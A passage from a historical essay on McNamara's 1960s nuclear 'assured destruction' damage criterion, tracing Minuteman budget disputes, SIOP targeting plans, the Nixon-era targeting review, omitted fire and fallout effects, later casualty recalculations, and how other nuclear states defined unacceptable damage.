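The criterion's sharpest test came in the budget debate of late 1963. The previous budget provided for 950 Minuteman missiles. McNamara wanted to approve 50 more in the coming year and reach 1,200 by mid-1969. The Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, wanted to approve 200 more at once.

Gordon, the budget director, thought McNamara's own analysis made even 50 questionable. Under expected factors, American forces could meet the criterion without any Minutemen. Under pessimistic factors, a force with 950 Minutemen would fall only two million deaths short of the required 68 million. Gordon wrote in his memorandum of 9 December that this "virtually" met the criterion.

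He drew a remarkably modest conclusion from this. His schedule would have delayed some missiles and still reached McNamara's total by 1968:

| Minuteman missiles deployed by end of fiscal year | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara's proposal | 600 | 800 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Gordon's recommendation | 600 | 750 | 850 | 950 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

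Gordon expected to save $571 million in new spending authority in the 1965 budget, mostly by slowing production of an improved Minuteman and postponing the replacement of older ones. He had evidence that the country might need no Minutemen at all, but he used it to ask for a force that would be at most 100 missiles smaller for a few years.

Gordon also set out three arguments against his proposal. The first was that estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, but he replied that the pessimistic case already made ample allowance for this. The other two were political. McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request substantially, and the other service chiefs had agreed to his figure. Congress and the public also might not accept a military budget that, for the first time, included no further build-up of strategic forces. Neither of these objections concerned whether 950 missiles were enough,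 so the criterion could not settle them.

McNamara rejected the Budget Bureau's ideas at a meeting on 27 November, five days after Kennedy's assassination. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963) reports that the participants agreed to send the dispute to President Johnson.

Major Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, doubted the Pentagon's method for a different reason. He noted that 450 missiles beyond the first 950 would cost about $2.7 billion and, if the United States struck first, might save another 45 million American and West European lives, at about $60 a life. Smith wondered whether it was absurd to set force requirements this way, but he thought the Pentagon's reasoning led there. Diminishing returns are no reason to stop buying while each purchase is still worth more than it costs. Smith himself preferred 50 to 200 new missiles,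 a range he based largely on keeping military pressure on Moscow until there was some political agreement, and not on any percentage of the Soviet population.

The published documents don't appear to include a reply from Johnson to Gordon. In December 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still listed "1,200 Minutemen vs. 1,000" among the issues for a meeting with the president, according to a note to Clifton's *Memorandum for the Record*. By November 1965 McNamara was describing 1,000 as the previously approved level. The Air Force therefore did not get the last 200 missiles, and the 50 that Gordon had wanted to put off went ahead.

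One thousand is also the smallest force in Gordon's table that fully met the criterion under pessimistic factors. But by December 1964 McNamara had raised the criterion's industrial requirement from half to more than two-thirds. On the 1963 estimates, even 1,400 Minutemen would destroy only 54 percent of industry under pessimistic factors, so no force in the table could have met the new requirement. The Pentagon may have revised its damage estimates by then, but if the requirement determined the force, it is still hard to explain why the planned force shrank as the requirement rose.

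Bundy's explanation, that McNamara chose a number Congress would find large enough, fits these events better. The criterion made 10,000 missiles look indefensible but gave no basis for choosing between 950 and 1,200, and the people who argued over that range relied mostly on other considerations.

### Stronger enemies and separate forces

Planners who keep the same damage criterion can still need more weapons, either because they assume a stronger opponent or because they want to be more certain of success.

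From 1965 McNamara's staff systematically assumed stronger opponents, and that year's memorandum gave special attention to Soviet threats beyond those in the intelligence estimates. The worst combined a large missile defence with missiles carrying several warheads that could each strike a separate target (MIRVs). McNamara had no evidence that the Soviets were developing MIRVs and did not think the combination likely. But his commitment to assured destruction regardless of cost made it hard to ignore even an unlikely threat.

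The imagined Soviet forces resembled American ones. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy MIRVs on the same date as the United States and would have 4,000 to 4,500 interceptors of a type the United States was then developing. An American advance could raise the American requirement, because planners had to allow for the Soviets copying it.

In 1966 McNamara recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a submarine missile with MIRVs, and putting MIRVs on 400 of the Minutemen. He kept the Minuteman force at 1,000, and Poseidon would go into existing submarines. The limit he had defended against the Air Force applied to missiles, and it held while the number of warheads grew.

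He did limit the threats he prepared for. The Soviet build-up he was guarding against would have cost Moscow about $30 billion over five years, raising its spending on strategic forces by roughly 40 percent. He considered anything more extreme too unlikely to justify action, and declined for the time being to build ten more missile submarines or a larger land-based missile. That decision depended on a judgement about Soviet intentions and budgets that could not be derived from the damage criterion.

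The hedging was reasonable up to a point, because planning only for the expected threat would have left less margin. By December 1966, according to the Defense Department, the Soviets were deploying protected long-range missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had predicted, though no faster than the "higher than expected" case that the American programme was based on. They had also begun to build a missile defence around Moscow.

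Planners could also raise the requirement by asking each type of force to meet the criterion alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that McNamara's staff thought of giving bombers, land-based missiles and submarines enough warheads to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons each. If each type had a 90 percent chance of succeeding and their failures were independent, the chance that all three failed would be one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a single type. This redundancy would triple the force without changing the criterion. If all three succeeded, they would deliver the equivalent of 1,200 megatons and, on the Pentagon's 1964 damage curve, kill 45 percent of the Soviet population, compared with 28 percent for one type alone.

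McNamara didn't state this as a formal rule in his memoranda, but he did describe the duplication as reassuring. In 1965 he calculated that the newer B-52 bombers could make up for a complete failure of the missiles against existing Soviet defences, and in 1966 that the surviving bombers could carry the whole payload needed for assured destruction. These calculations fit poorly with his case against the new bomber, which depended on missiles being enough.

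McNamara's last criterion required the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population, and by early 1969 American forces were well above that level. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) cites a White House staff estimate that they could kill 90 million Soviet people, or 40 percent of the population, even after a Soviet first strike under the highest threat considered.

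### The war plan

The plan for using these weapons was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Officials have never declassified a complete version. The best evidence from McNamara's time is a June 1964 review by the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University, obtained and published the review.

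According to the review, the top priority was to destroy the enemy's military power, beginning with its nuclear forces. Extending the attack to cities and industry was a "secondary concern". Only one of the plan's five options included urban and industrial targets, and it called for destroying 70 percent of industrial floor space. The aim of that option resembles assured destruction. However, McNamara's 1963 criterion called for destroying only half of industry, and it measured industrial capacity instead of floor space.

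The war planners also judged sufficiency target by target, whereas McNamara's criterion applied to the total damage to a country. The SIOP required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to each target, or 95 percent for the most important nuclear ones. If one warhead had a 70 percent chance of destroying a target, two would have a 91 percent chance and three would have 97 percent, so a planner would send two to meet the lower standard and three to meet the higher one. Because the standard applied to every target, the number of weapons needed rose with the length of the target list, which grew whenever the Soviets built something new. McNamara had tried to avoid this kind of open-ended requirement when he bought weapons.

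Burr gives the number of weapons assigned to each option in 1971, after MIRVs had begun to enter the force. The figures cover the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries.

| Kind of strike | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | Military, urban and industrial | 4,200 | 6,500 |
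| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Military, urban and industrial | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Attacking cities and industry as well took 700 more weapons in a pre-emptive strike and 800 more in retaliation, at most a fifth of the total. The rest went to military targets, although official policy was not to buy strategic weapons specifically for attacking them. In its report for the State Department and other agencies, the 1973 working group explained that cautious planning for retaliation had produced far more warheads than the urban and industrial targets required, and that the SIOP assigned the surplus to military targets. McNamara had bought the extra warheads as insurance for assured destruction, but they served a different strategy.

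The criterion did affect the plan in some ways. The National Security Archive sees McNamara's influence in the Joint Staff's discussion of how to destroy China as a "viable" society. The officers first considered killing 30 percent of the Chinese population, or 212 million people, but found that this would take an "exorbitant weight of effort" because 84 percent of the population lived in the countryside. They instead suggested attacking 30 cities, which would kill 30 percent of the urban population and destroy half of industrial floor space, and judged that China would then no longer be a viable nation. This kept the 30 percent figure but applied it only to the urban population, which lowered the number of people to be killed to about 34 million, or 5 percent of the country.

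Whether the plan aimed at cities is still disputed. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of SAC, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." That is hard to reconcile with an option that included urban and industrial targets, or with the proposal for China. He may have meant that killing civilians was never the purpose, which is consistent with the 1964 guidance measuring success against the Soviet Union by floor space. Even so, the Defense Department estimated in the early 1960s that an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million Soviet people, the same number of deaths that McNamara specified in his criterion of December 1964.

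McNamara bore some responsibility for the war plans. *HAK Talking Points DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972), a paper for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, traces the targeting policy to a document that McNamara's own staff wrote in the early 1960s and that had changed little since. McNamara changed his reasons for buying weapons but left the instructions for using them mostly alone. A possible reason, according to the National Security Archive, is that he was confident he and the president could improvise an attack if war came, without relying on the SIOP's options.

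The public heard about percentages of population and industry to be destroyed and took these for the war plan. The 1973 working group found that the popular view, official statements and the actual targeting policy all differed from one another.

### The Nixon reviews

Nixon and Kissinger received their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after Nixon took office, and it startled them. Burr recounts that they could not imagine using such huge strikes in a crisis over Europe or Asia and doubted that an adversary would believe the threat. Kissinger later called the plan a "horror strategy".

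That June, Nixon replaced McNamara's tests for buying weapons with four criteria of "sufficiency". The United States was to keep an assured ability to retaliate, avoid giving the Soviets a reason to strike first, ensure that the Soviets could not do much more damage to American cities and industry than they would suffer themselves, and build a light missile defence. A fixed percentage of Soviet losses could not measure the second criterion, which concerned Soviet incentives, or the third, which compared the two sides. The 1973 working group found the four criteria vague and noted that they gave no guidance on targeting.

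Changing the war plan took much longer. In 1972 a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, drafted a new targeting policy. Its main aim was to end a nuclear war quickly and at a low level of destruction, through smaller strikes with clear limits. If that failed, American forces would try to minimise the enemy's remaining military power and its ability to recover. A working group endorsed both aims in 1973 and named the targets it considered critical to recovery: the regime and its controls, key economic resources, and the forces, especially conventional ones, that could keep order, seize outside resources or go on threatening the United States and its allies. Nixon signed the new policy in January 1974.

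The aim of preventing recovery was not very new. The 1964 guidance already included the goal of removing the enemy "from the category of a major industrial power", before Kissinger told Nixon that the largest strikes would now aim at "inhibiting the early return of the Soviet Union to major power status". As with McNamara's missiles in 1963, the number changed less than the rationale for it. In April 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered planners to inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of the enemy's war-supporting economy, close to the 70 percent of floor space in the old plan.

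The working group admitted that attacks on recovery targets would still kill a great many people, since those targets were in and around cities. Burr similarly criticizes Kissinger for never explaining how destroying an economic structure differed in practice from killing the people in it.

The order in which targets received weapons did change. Strategic nuclear targets had come first under the old policy. According to the *HAK Talking Points DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing*, planners would now assign weapons to urban and industrial targets first, using those most likely to survive, probably submarine missiles. The United States would hold these weapons in reserve to deter attacks on its own cities. In this respect, the Nixon policy brought the war plan closer to assured destruction than it had been under McNamara, even as officials were abandoning that as their stated aim. The revised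 SIOP took effect in early 1976, and by the end of the decade the Carter administration had given recovery targets less importance.

### Where the number had force

The criterion restrained the armed services when McNamara used it to refuse them money. He controlled the budget proposal, and he could count missiles. The criterion set a minimum amount of damage, but it became a limit on purchases because he treated meeting it as a reason to stop buying. When he was less willing to stop, as with Poseidon, he kept the same requirement and planned against a stronger enemy. Gordon could use the number to argue against McNamara only because the Pentagon had circulated its assumptions and results within the government, and even then the president's other advisers had political reasons to ignore the result.

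None of these conditions held for the war plan. The officers who wrote it followed separate instructions, and few outsiders could examine it. When Kissinger visited SAC headquarters in March 1970 to learn about the SIOP, SAC's commander reported that his staff had "deliberately" left out certain aspects.

Even officials who disliked assured destruction saw the value of a fixed requirement. The 1973 working group warned in the State Department report that military planners might use the aim of preventing recovery to demand many more weapons, because Soviet forces would contribute to any recovery. Advocates of particular programmes could then lobby for them throughout the government. The group recommended precise guidelines on what to buy, because the aim was too general for anyone to work out a list of weapons from it.

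## Would that much damage have deterred Moscow, and how could anyone tell?

Soviet leaders would very probably have refused to risk losing a fifth or a quarter of their population, but there is no evidence that they would have accepted half that loss, or even a tenth of it. McNamara's analysts counted only the damage they could predict with some confidence, so a force that just met the criterion in their calculations would probably have killed many more people than the criterion required.

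### What the percentages left out

In the 1966 draft on missile defence, the Defense Department expressed the criterion as destruction "by blast and radiation alone". The radiation comes partly from a burst at the moment of the explosion and partly from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind, mainly from weapons that explode near the ground. The 1964 damage table must include some fallout deaths, because its estimates are lower if the Soviets built shelters. The 1966 wording leaves out fire, as well as deaths from untreated injuries, disease and hunger in the months after an attack.

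Planners ignored fire even though they did not think it unlikely. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explained that they preferred to rely on effects they could control or predict, and the spread of fire depends on the weather and on details of building construction. The Office, a research agency of Congress, thought this proper for a military plan, which has to destroy key targets even in unfavorable conditions. But it warned other readers that the actual damage would probably be greater than the military calculated.

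Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, later wrote a book about the omission, *Whole World on Fire*. She found that damage from a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. That means 4 to 25 times the area, since area grows with the square of distance. Eden concluded that the government had built far more warheads than its war plans needed. A critical review in Physics Today, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, objected that specialists had known about fire for years and that Eden had mistaken common knowledge for a concealed discovery. But in Physics Today's *Book review on fire*, an analyst who had studied blast for decades agreed with Eden that early targeting might have been different if fire had received as much effort as blast. The two views are compatible,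 because specialists can know about an effect that planners leave out of their formulas.

One such formula appears in a classified 1979 report by Science Applications, a Pentagon contractor, which McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001), in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, quote at length. It estimates the share of a city's population that *n* identical weapons would kill:

**D = 1 − Q^(n^A)**

Q is the share of the population that survives a single weapon. A, normally below one, corrects for the uneven spread of people and the overlap between the weapons' effects. Suppose one weapon kills 40 percent of a city, so Q is 0.6. Four weapons would kill 87 percent if they acted independently (A = 1), and 74 percent if A were 0.7.

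The analysts who derived Q and A counted only blast and the initial burst of radiation, leaving out fallout as well as fire. Their method also assumes that everyone is indoors at night in multistorey concrete buildings, which lower the estimate, and has no warning, which raises it. The contractor liked the method because the Pentagon already had it and it needed little computing power.

Later deaths among the survivors could have been as important as any of this. The Office of Technology Assessment expected millions of further deaths, and perhaps tens of millions, in the months and years after an all-out attack. It said survivors would have to raise production to match consumption and wear before their stocks ran out. If they failed, the later damage could be as devastating as the explosions. Nobody knew how to estimate the chance that industrial civilisation would collapse in the areas attacked.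 Targeting Soviet recovery had been official US policy for five years when the report was published, yet according to its appendix summarising the executive branch's own studies, the problem of national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis".

Some effects would have reached far beyond the Soviet Union. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the National Academy of Sciences thought in 1975 that a large nuclear war might destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone layer. In 1983, long after McNamara had left office, scientists first described nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Climate modellers estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The size of this effect is still disputed, partly because it depends on how much cities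 would burn, which the targeting formulas left out. A damage criterion sets only a minimum, with no upper limit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020) proposes that governments ask "How much is too much?" as well as how much is enough, and calls for new studies of which numbers of weapons, yields and targets would make nuclear winter less likely.

The omissions made sense for a planner who wanted to guarantee a minimum level of damage, but they make less sense in an argument about deterrence, which depends on the damage Soviet leaders expected. If those leaders expected fires, epidemics and famine, American forces deterred them more strongly than the percentages imply, and a smaller force might have had the same effect.

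### The 2001 recalculation

McKinzie and colleagues worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had built its own model of nuclear war from public data. They asked how much damage a small part of the American arsenal could do to Russian cities. In their first scenario, one Trident submarine fires 24 missiles with eight 475-kiloton warheads each, or 192 warheads in all. In the second, 150 Minuteman missiles carry one 300-kiloton warhead each. To choose targets, the researchers used a detailed population map to count the people living within four kilometres of each point, then picked the points with the highest totals that were at least eight kilometres apart.

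They then calculated the deaths in three ways. The first assumes that everyone is in a reinforced-concrete building and dies only if the building is badly damaged. The second uses the blast model from the Office of Technology Assessment's study. The third uses a model by the physicist Theodore Postol, in which fires merge and kill people over a much wider area. In all three, every warhead explodes in the air. The percentages below are shares of Russia's 152 million people.

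| Attack | Concrete buildings | Blast model | Mass-fire model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submarine, 192 warheads | 17.6 million (12%) | 34.9 million (23%) | 54.3 million (36%) |
| 150 Minuteman missiles | 9.4 million (6%) | 31.5 million (21%) | 56.2 million (37%) |

By the first method, the Minuteman attack falls far short of McNamara's last criterion, 20 to 25 percent of the population. It just meets the criterion by the second method and greatly exceeds it by the third. The choice of casualty model changes the result sixfold, more than any of McNamara's revisions changed the percentages. On the mass-fire model, the submarine kills slightly fewer people than the Minutemen, despite having more and larger warheads. This is because the researchers assumed that the eight warheads from each missile had to land within 200 kilometres of one another, so attacking an isolated city such as Murmansk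 would have wasted most of a missile's warheads.

McKinzie and colleagues also recalculated how many weapons it would take to threaten a quarter of a country's people. They drew circles with a radius of nine kilometres, the distance to which a 475-kiloton air burst would cause mass fire in Postol's model, and counted everyone inside. The same weapon would severely damage ordinary reinforced-concrete buildings only out to about two kilometres. Covering a quarter of the population took 51 circles for Russia, 124 for the United States, 19 for Britain and 368 for China.

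Fifty-one warheads of this size amount to about 31 equivalent megatons. On the Pentagon's 1964 curve, killing a quarter of the Soviet population took roughly 330 one-megaton warheads, assuming no new shelters. Part of the difference is that Russia had fewer people than the Soviet Union. A quarter of Russia's population in 1999 was 38 million, and the 1964 curve reaches that many deaths at about 160 warheads. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the newer estimate counts deaths from fire, though Russians also lived more densely in cities than Soviet citizens had in the 1960s.

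The figure of 51 weapons favours the case for small arsenals because it counts everyone in the circles as lost and is based on the assumption that every weapon arrives and explodes. At the 80 percent reliability that the researchers assumed for Trident missiles, an attacker would need to launch about 64, and more if an enemy had struck first. The recalculation also takes the 25 percent from McNamara. It shows that this much damage required fewer weapons than the Pentagon thought, but not whether less damage would have deterred Soviet leaders.

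### One bomb on one city

A simple model helps to separate the disagreements. A leader who is thinking of attacking holds back if

**p × L > G,**

where L is how bad the leader thinks the retaliation would be, p is the leader's estimate of the chance that it would happen, and G is what the attack would gain. G includes escaping any danger that the leader sees in waiting. McNamara's criterion specified physical damage, which affects L. It did not include any estimate of G. Suppose a leader values a prize at 10 units and rates the threatened damage at 100. The threat deters if the leader thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in ten. If the leader puts it at one in twenty, the damage would have to be twice as bad, or the threat more believable.

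McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, argued in 1969 that L was enormous even for very small attacks. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that any leader would know beforehand that a decision that lost the country even one city was "a catastrophic blunder". He thought losing ten would be worse than anything in history, and he called losing a hundred unthinkable. If he was right, the argument over whether 950 or 1,200 Minutemen were enough involved far more damage than any political leader would consider. But Bundy based his view on his experience of how presidents and their advisers think, and he had no comparable experience of the Politburo.

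Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010), in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics*, quote Bundy in support of a force of 311 weapons. One of the three is an Air Force colonel and the other two are professors at Air Force schools. They assume that all leaders want a state to rule and that weapons beyond the first few make little difference to them. As evidence, they cite Stephen Walt's observation that American officials would worry less about North Korea or Iran acquiring a few weapons if a few weapons made no difference. They also estimate that a single 300-kiloton bomb over Trafalgar Square on a workday would kill about 240,000 people immediately.

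Their number, 311, is the sum of 100 land-based missiles, 192 submarine missiles and 19 bombers. It reflects their wish to keep all three types of force and is not derived from any of the above. If an attack destroyed half of these weapons, more than 150 would remain, and they thought no state could withstand that many. They wrote that two weapons would be enough in theory, one that an enemy might destroy and one that it knew it could not. They acknowledged that 311 "may not be the answer".

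Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, attacked this kind of argument before the criterion existed. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only an insane adventurer would attack, even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He calculated that a bomber, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack of that size. Any bombers already in the air would still have to get past alert defences. This is a strong objection to counting weapons before a first strike, and supporters of small forces have mostly accepted it and put their weapons on submarines.

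Wohlstetter's second point is harder to assess. He thought that a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs "within tolerable limits", and that the few planes that might get through would do very little damage compared with what Russia had suffered before. This comparison treats past suffering as a measure of what Soviet leaders would accept in future, an argument that became important again in the 1970s.

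### War losses and evacuation plans

The Soviet Union lost some 27 million people in the Second World War, about one in seven. The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that a country which had lost perhaps 60 million citizens to wars, famine and purges since 1914 must define unacceptable damage differently from the United States. On this view, McNamara had chosen a loss that would horrify Americans and wrongly assumed it would horrify the Politburo equally.

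The argument has an obvious weakness, because endurance under attack is evidence about whether a state would surrender, not whether it would start a war. Germany invaded in 1941 and the alternative to fighting was conquest, so Soviet leaders did not choose their losses in return for some gain. The deaths were also spread over four years, during which the government and its eastern factories kept working and the country still had allies. A leader who remembered that war might be more afraid of another one.

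Critics also pointed to Soviet civil defence. At a hearing in April 1976, recorded in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Senator William Proxmire read out a warning from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that an "asymmetry" had developed, with the Soviets planning to evacuate their cities, building shelters in outlying areas and training well over half the population. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who had helped to survey the bomb damage at Hiroshima, testified that most of the few people who had used shelters there had survived, even directly under the explosion. He argued that if the Soviet Union attacked American forces, its threat to the unprotected American population might deter the United States from retaliating.

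Proxmire thought "asymmetry" sounded like a fancy word for "gap", and recalled that earlier gaps had turned out to be imaginary or unimportant. He also asked whether the programme showed that the Soviets were willing to fight a nuclear war or that they feared American strength would make one unavoidable; the shelters and drills are consistent with either explanation.

In the government's calculations, a successful evacuation could have kept Soviet deaths below McNamara's minimum for population. The Office of Technology Assessment collected official estimates of deaths from an American retaliation against military and economic targets. They ranged from 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population if people stayed where they were, and from 9 to 14 percent if they evacuated. The same attacks would still have done 70 to 90 percent damage to the economic targets. If the United States also aimed weapons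 at the evacuated people, estimated deaths rose to at least 22 percent.

Science Applications studied that last possibility in its 1979 report. It used 60 million deaths in a population of 246 million as a benchmark, which is close to McNamara's quarter, and argued that anyone serious about targeting population would have to locate and attack the evacuees. Planners could not then use those weapons against industry. The deaths had originally stood for the destruction of Soviet society, but planners who kept the number fixed would now spare factories to kill people in the countryside.

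There were good reasons to doubt that an evacuation would have saved so many. The official studies covered a Soviet first strike and an American reply, and did not examine how long people could stay in the countryside. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that evacuees would need food, clean water, medicine and protection from one another. Emptying the cities would have taken time and been hard to hide, and the United States could have used the warning to put more bombers and submarines on alert. A Soviet leader would have had to trust the plan completely to treat 9 percent as the likely loss.

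After the Cold War, former Soviet officials gave some direct evidence. In interviews for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, General Andrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 percent of industry. Brezhnev was then supposed to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev was visibly shaken and repeatedly asked the defence minister whether this was really only an exercise.

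This account counts against the idea that Soviet leaders took mass death calmly. But it is one officer's memory from about two decades later, and 80 million was nearly a third of the population, well above McNamara's last criterion. We cannot tell from Brezhnev's distress at that figure how he would have reacted to 50 million, or to one million. The Soviet Union also kept building missiles throughout the decade, so a horror of nuclear war did not lead its leaders to accept a small arsenal.

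### Did the criterion threaten the right things?

The strategist Keith Payne objects to the planners' method as well as their choice of percentages. *How Much is Enough?* (Payne, 2010) argues that planners chose a set of targets, counted the weapons needed to destroy them, and then treated that number as if it guaranteed deterrence. Only the weapon count is a calculation. Whether the threat deters depends on the opponent's goals, beliefs, willingness to take risks and understanding of the threat, which vary between leaders and crises. Payne concludes that no number of nuclear weapons can be linked predictably to deterrence.

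Payne and Costlow (2023), in *Back to the Future*, accuse McNamara of "mirror imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders valued what American leaders valued. They praise the 1973 working group on nuclear policy for rejecting that assumption when it chose new targets. They have some evidence that Washington misread Moscow. In 1963 American intelligence saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, but by 1968 it judged that they had reached parity.

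Defense Secretary Harold Brown took a similar view in 1980. He wanted the United States to be able to threaten whatever Soviet leaders valued most, including their military forces and their "power structure". Payne (2016), in *Why Do US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter for Deterrence?*, adds that leaders have often accepted a high risk of destroying their own societies for some other goal, though he gives no examples there.

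The distinction between society and power is less sharp than this suggests. Even a government that cared only about staying in control would need cities, railways and factories, and the destruction of half of Soviet industry would have threatened its armies and authority. Brown's alternative was also a judgement about what Soviet leaders valued. It may have been a better-informed one, but observers cannot measure how much a leader values a bunker any more easily than how much he values a city.

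Payne's argument about p is stronger than his argument about L. A president who destroyed Soviet cities would have risked the destruction of American ones, and McNamara said in 1962 that using a small force against the cities of a major nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide". In 1970 General Andrew Goodpaster assured Nixon that the American capability for assured destruction was very high. Nixon replied, "But what about the risks we would take if we do that?" The threat was much less believable as an answer to an invasion of West Germany than as an answer to an all-out attack, which would leave the United States with little to lose. Threatening to kill more Soviet citizens could make it even less believable.

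Payne recommends a varied and flexible arsenal because nobody can know in advance which threat will work. This is a reasonable precaution against weapons that fail or opponents who act unexpectedly, but it provides no way to decide when the arsenal is sufficient. McNamara adopted a criterion to solve that problem. Uncertainty about how many weapons are needed to deter also does not imply that more weapons deter better. Payne accepts that both approaches involve speculation and calls his own more prudent.

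### British, French, Russian and Indian answers

Other nuclear states faced the same question with fewer weapons, and they mostly did not copy McNamara's percentages.

Britain chose a place. Under what officials called the Moscow criterion, British forces had to be able to destroy the Soviet capital, the centre of a highly centralised state. Unfortunately for the planners, Moscow was also the one Soviet city with missile defences, and Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to get its Polaris missiles through them. In 1978 officials under the diplomat Antony Duff and the scientist Ronald Mason reopened the question while studying what should replace Polaris. Their options for unacceptable damage included:

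- disabling the main organs of Soviet government in and around Moscow
- causing Moscow and a few other large cities to break down
- causing Leningrad and about nine other cities to break down, leaving Moscow alone
- doing grave but lesser damage to about 30 targets outside Moscow.

A city counted as broken down when it could no longer function as an organised community. The last two options avoided the missile defences, so the choice of criterion affected which weapons Britain needed. The foreign secretary, David Owen, wanted cheaper cruise missiles and thought the prospect of a million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter Moscow. That was about 0.4 percent of the Soviet population, a fiftieth of McNamara's lowest figure. Each position suited a particular weapon, much as small numbers had suited the US Navy in 1959.

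French strategists started from G. General Pierre Gallois and others argued that a weaker country could deter a stronger one by threatening losses greater than the value of conquering it. France was a smaller prize than the United States, so it needed to threaten less. Of these approaches, only this one compares the damage with what the attacker wants, but the comparison is hard to make because nobody knew what France was worth to Moscow. French leaders also sometimes cited large figures. By a well-known account, Charles de Gaulle said that nobody would lightly attack people who could kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million French. Eighty million was about a third of the Soviet population, more than McNamara required for a superpower.

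Russian military writers distinguish "unacceptable" damage, which would ruin the enemy as a functioning state, from "deterrent" damage, which may be much smaller. Russia's military doctrine of 2000 called for forces that could inflict a set level of damage on any aggressor. Russian officials explained this as damage that the opponent itself would find unacceptable and that would outweigh the expected benefits of attacking. The definition resembles the French one, but Russia could apply it to a limited strike in a regional war as well as to all-out retaliation. It contains no percentage because the amount depends on the opponent and what is at stake.

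India stated in 2003 that its retaliation for a nuclear first strike would be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage", but it did not say how much damage that meant. Without a number, rivals cannot calculate how much protection would bring their losses below the threshold, and Indian planners can keep what they call a credible minimum deterrent without proving that it meets a target. The drawback is that outsiders cannot use the policy to argue that India has enough weapons, the way Kermit Gordon of the Budget Bureau used McNamara's criterion to argue that the United States had enough.

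These answers range from a million deaths to tens of millions. At least one names a capital city, and at least one states no amount. If deterrence had a known threshold, independent governments facing the same opponent would probably have agreed more closely. Instead, their criteria tended to follow the forces they had or wanted.

### What the absence of nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, which is what McNamara's criterion predicted. It is also what Bundy's argument predicted, and what one would expect if Soviet leaders had never wanted to attack at all. For any two explanations, the record should change their relative odds only by the ratio

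**P(no war | first explanation) ÷ P(no war | second explanation).**

If a threat to a quarter of the Soviet population made peace 97 percent likely, and a threat to one city would have made it 96 percent likely, the ratio of the two probabilities is almost exactly one. Decades of peace would then give someone who already agreed with Bundy that a threat to one city was enough almost no reason to change their mind.

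The criterion was also never tested at its stated level. American forces could kill far more than 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population; in 1969 the White House estimated 40 percent. To find the threshold, someone would have had to reduce the threatened damage step by step until the Soviet Union attacked.

The belief that deterrence was very reliable rests on a fairly short record. Twenty-seven years passed between the end of 1964, when McNamara was defending a quarter of the population as the damage criterion, and the Soviet collapse in 1991. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent every year, independently, the chance of avoiding one for that whole period would still have been about 6 percent. A much lower annual risk is more plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from what is known about the crises and the people involved, because the number of years without nuclear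 war cannot establish it.

The Carnegie Endowment's paper calls it nearly impossible to prove that nuclear deterrence has or has not worked. Yet it suggests that the United States and Russia could deter each other with much smaller arsenals, because the seven other nuclear states, none of which had more than about 300 weapons, had not come close to needing to use them. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who insists that deterrence requires thousands of weapons. But Britain and France also had American protection, and several of the others had different enemies and less to fight over. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear-armed submarines, presumably because it did not believe that Britain would use nuclear weapons over the islands.

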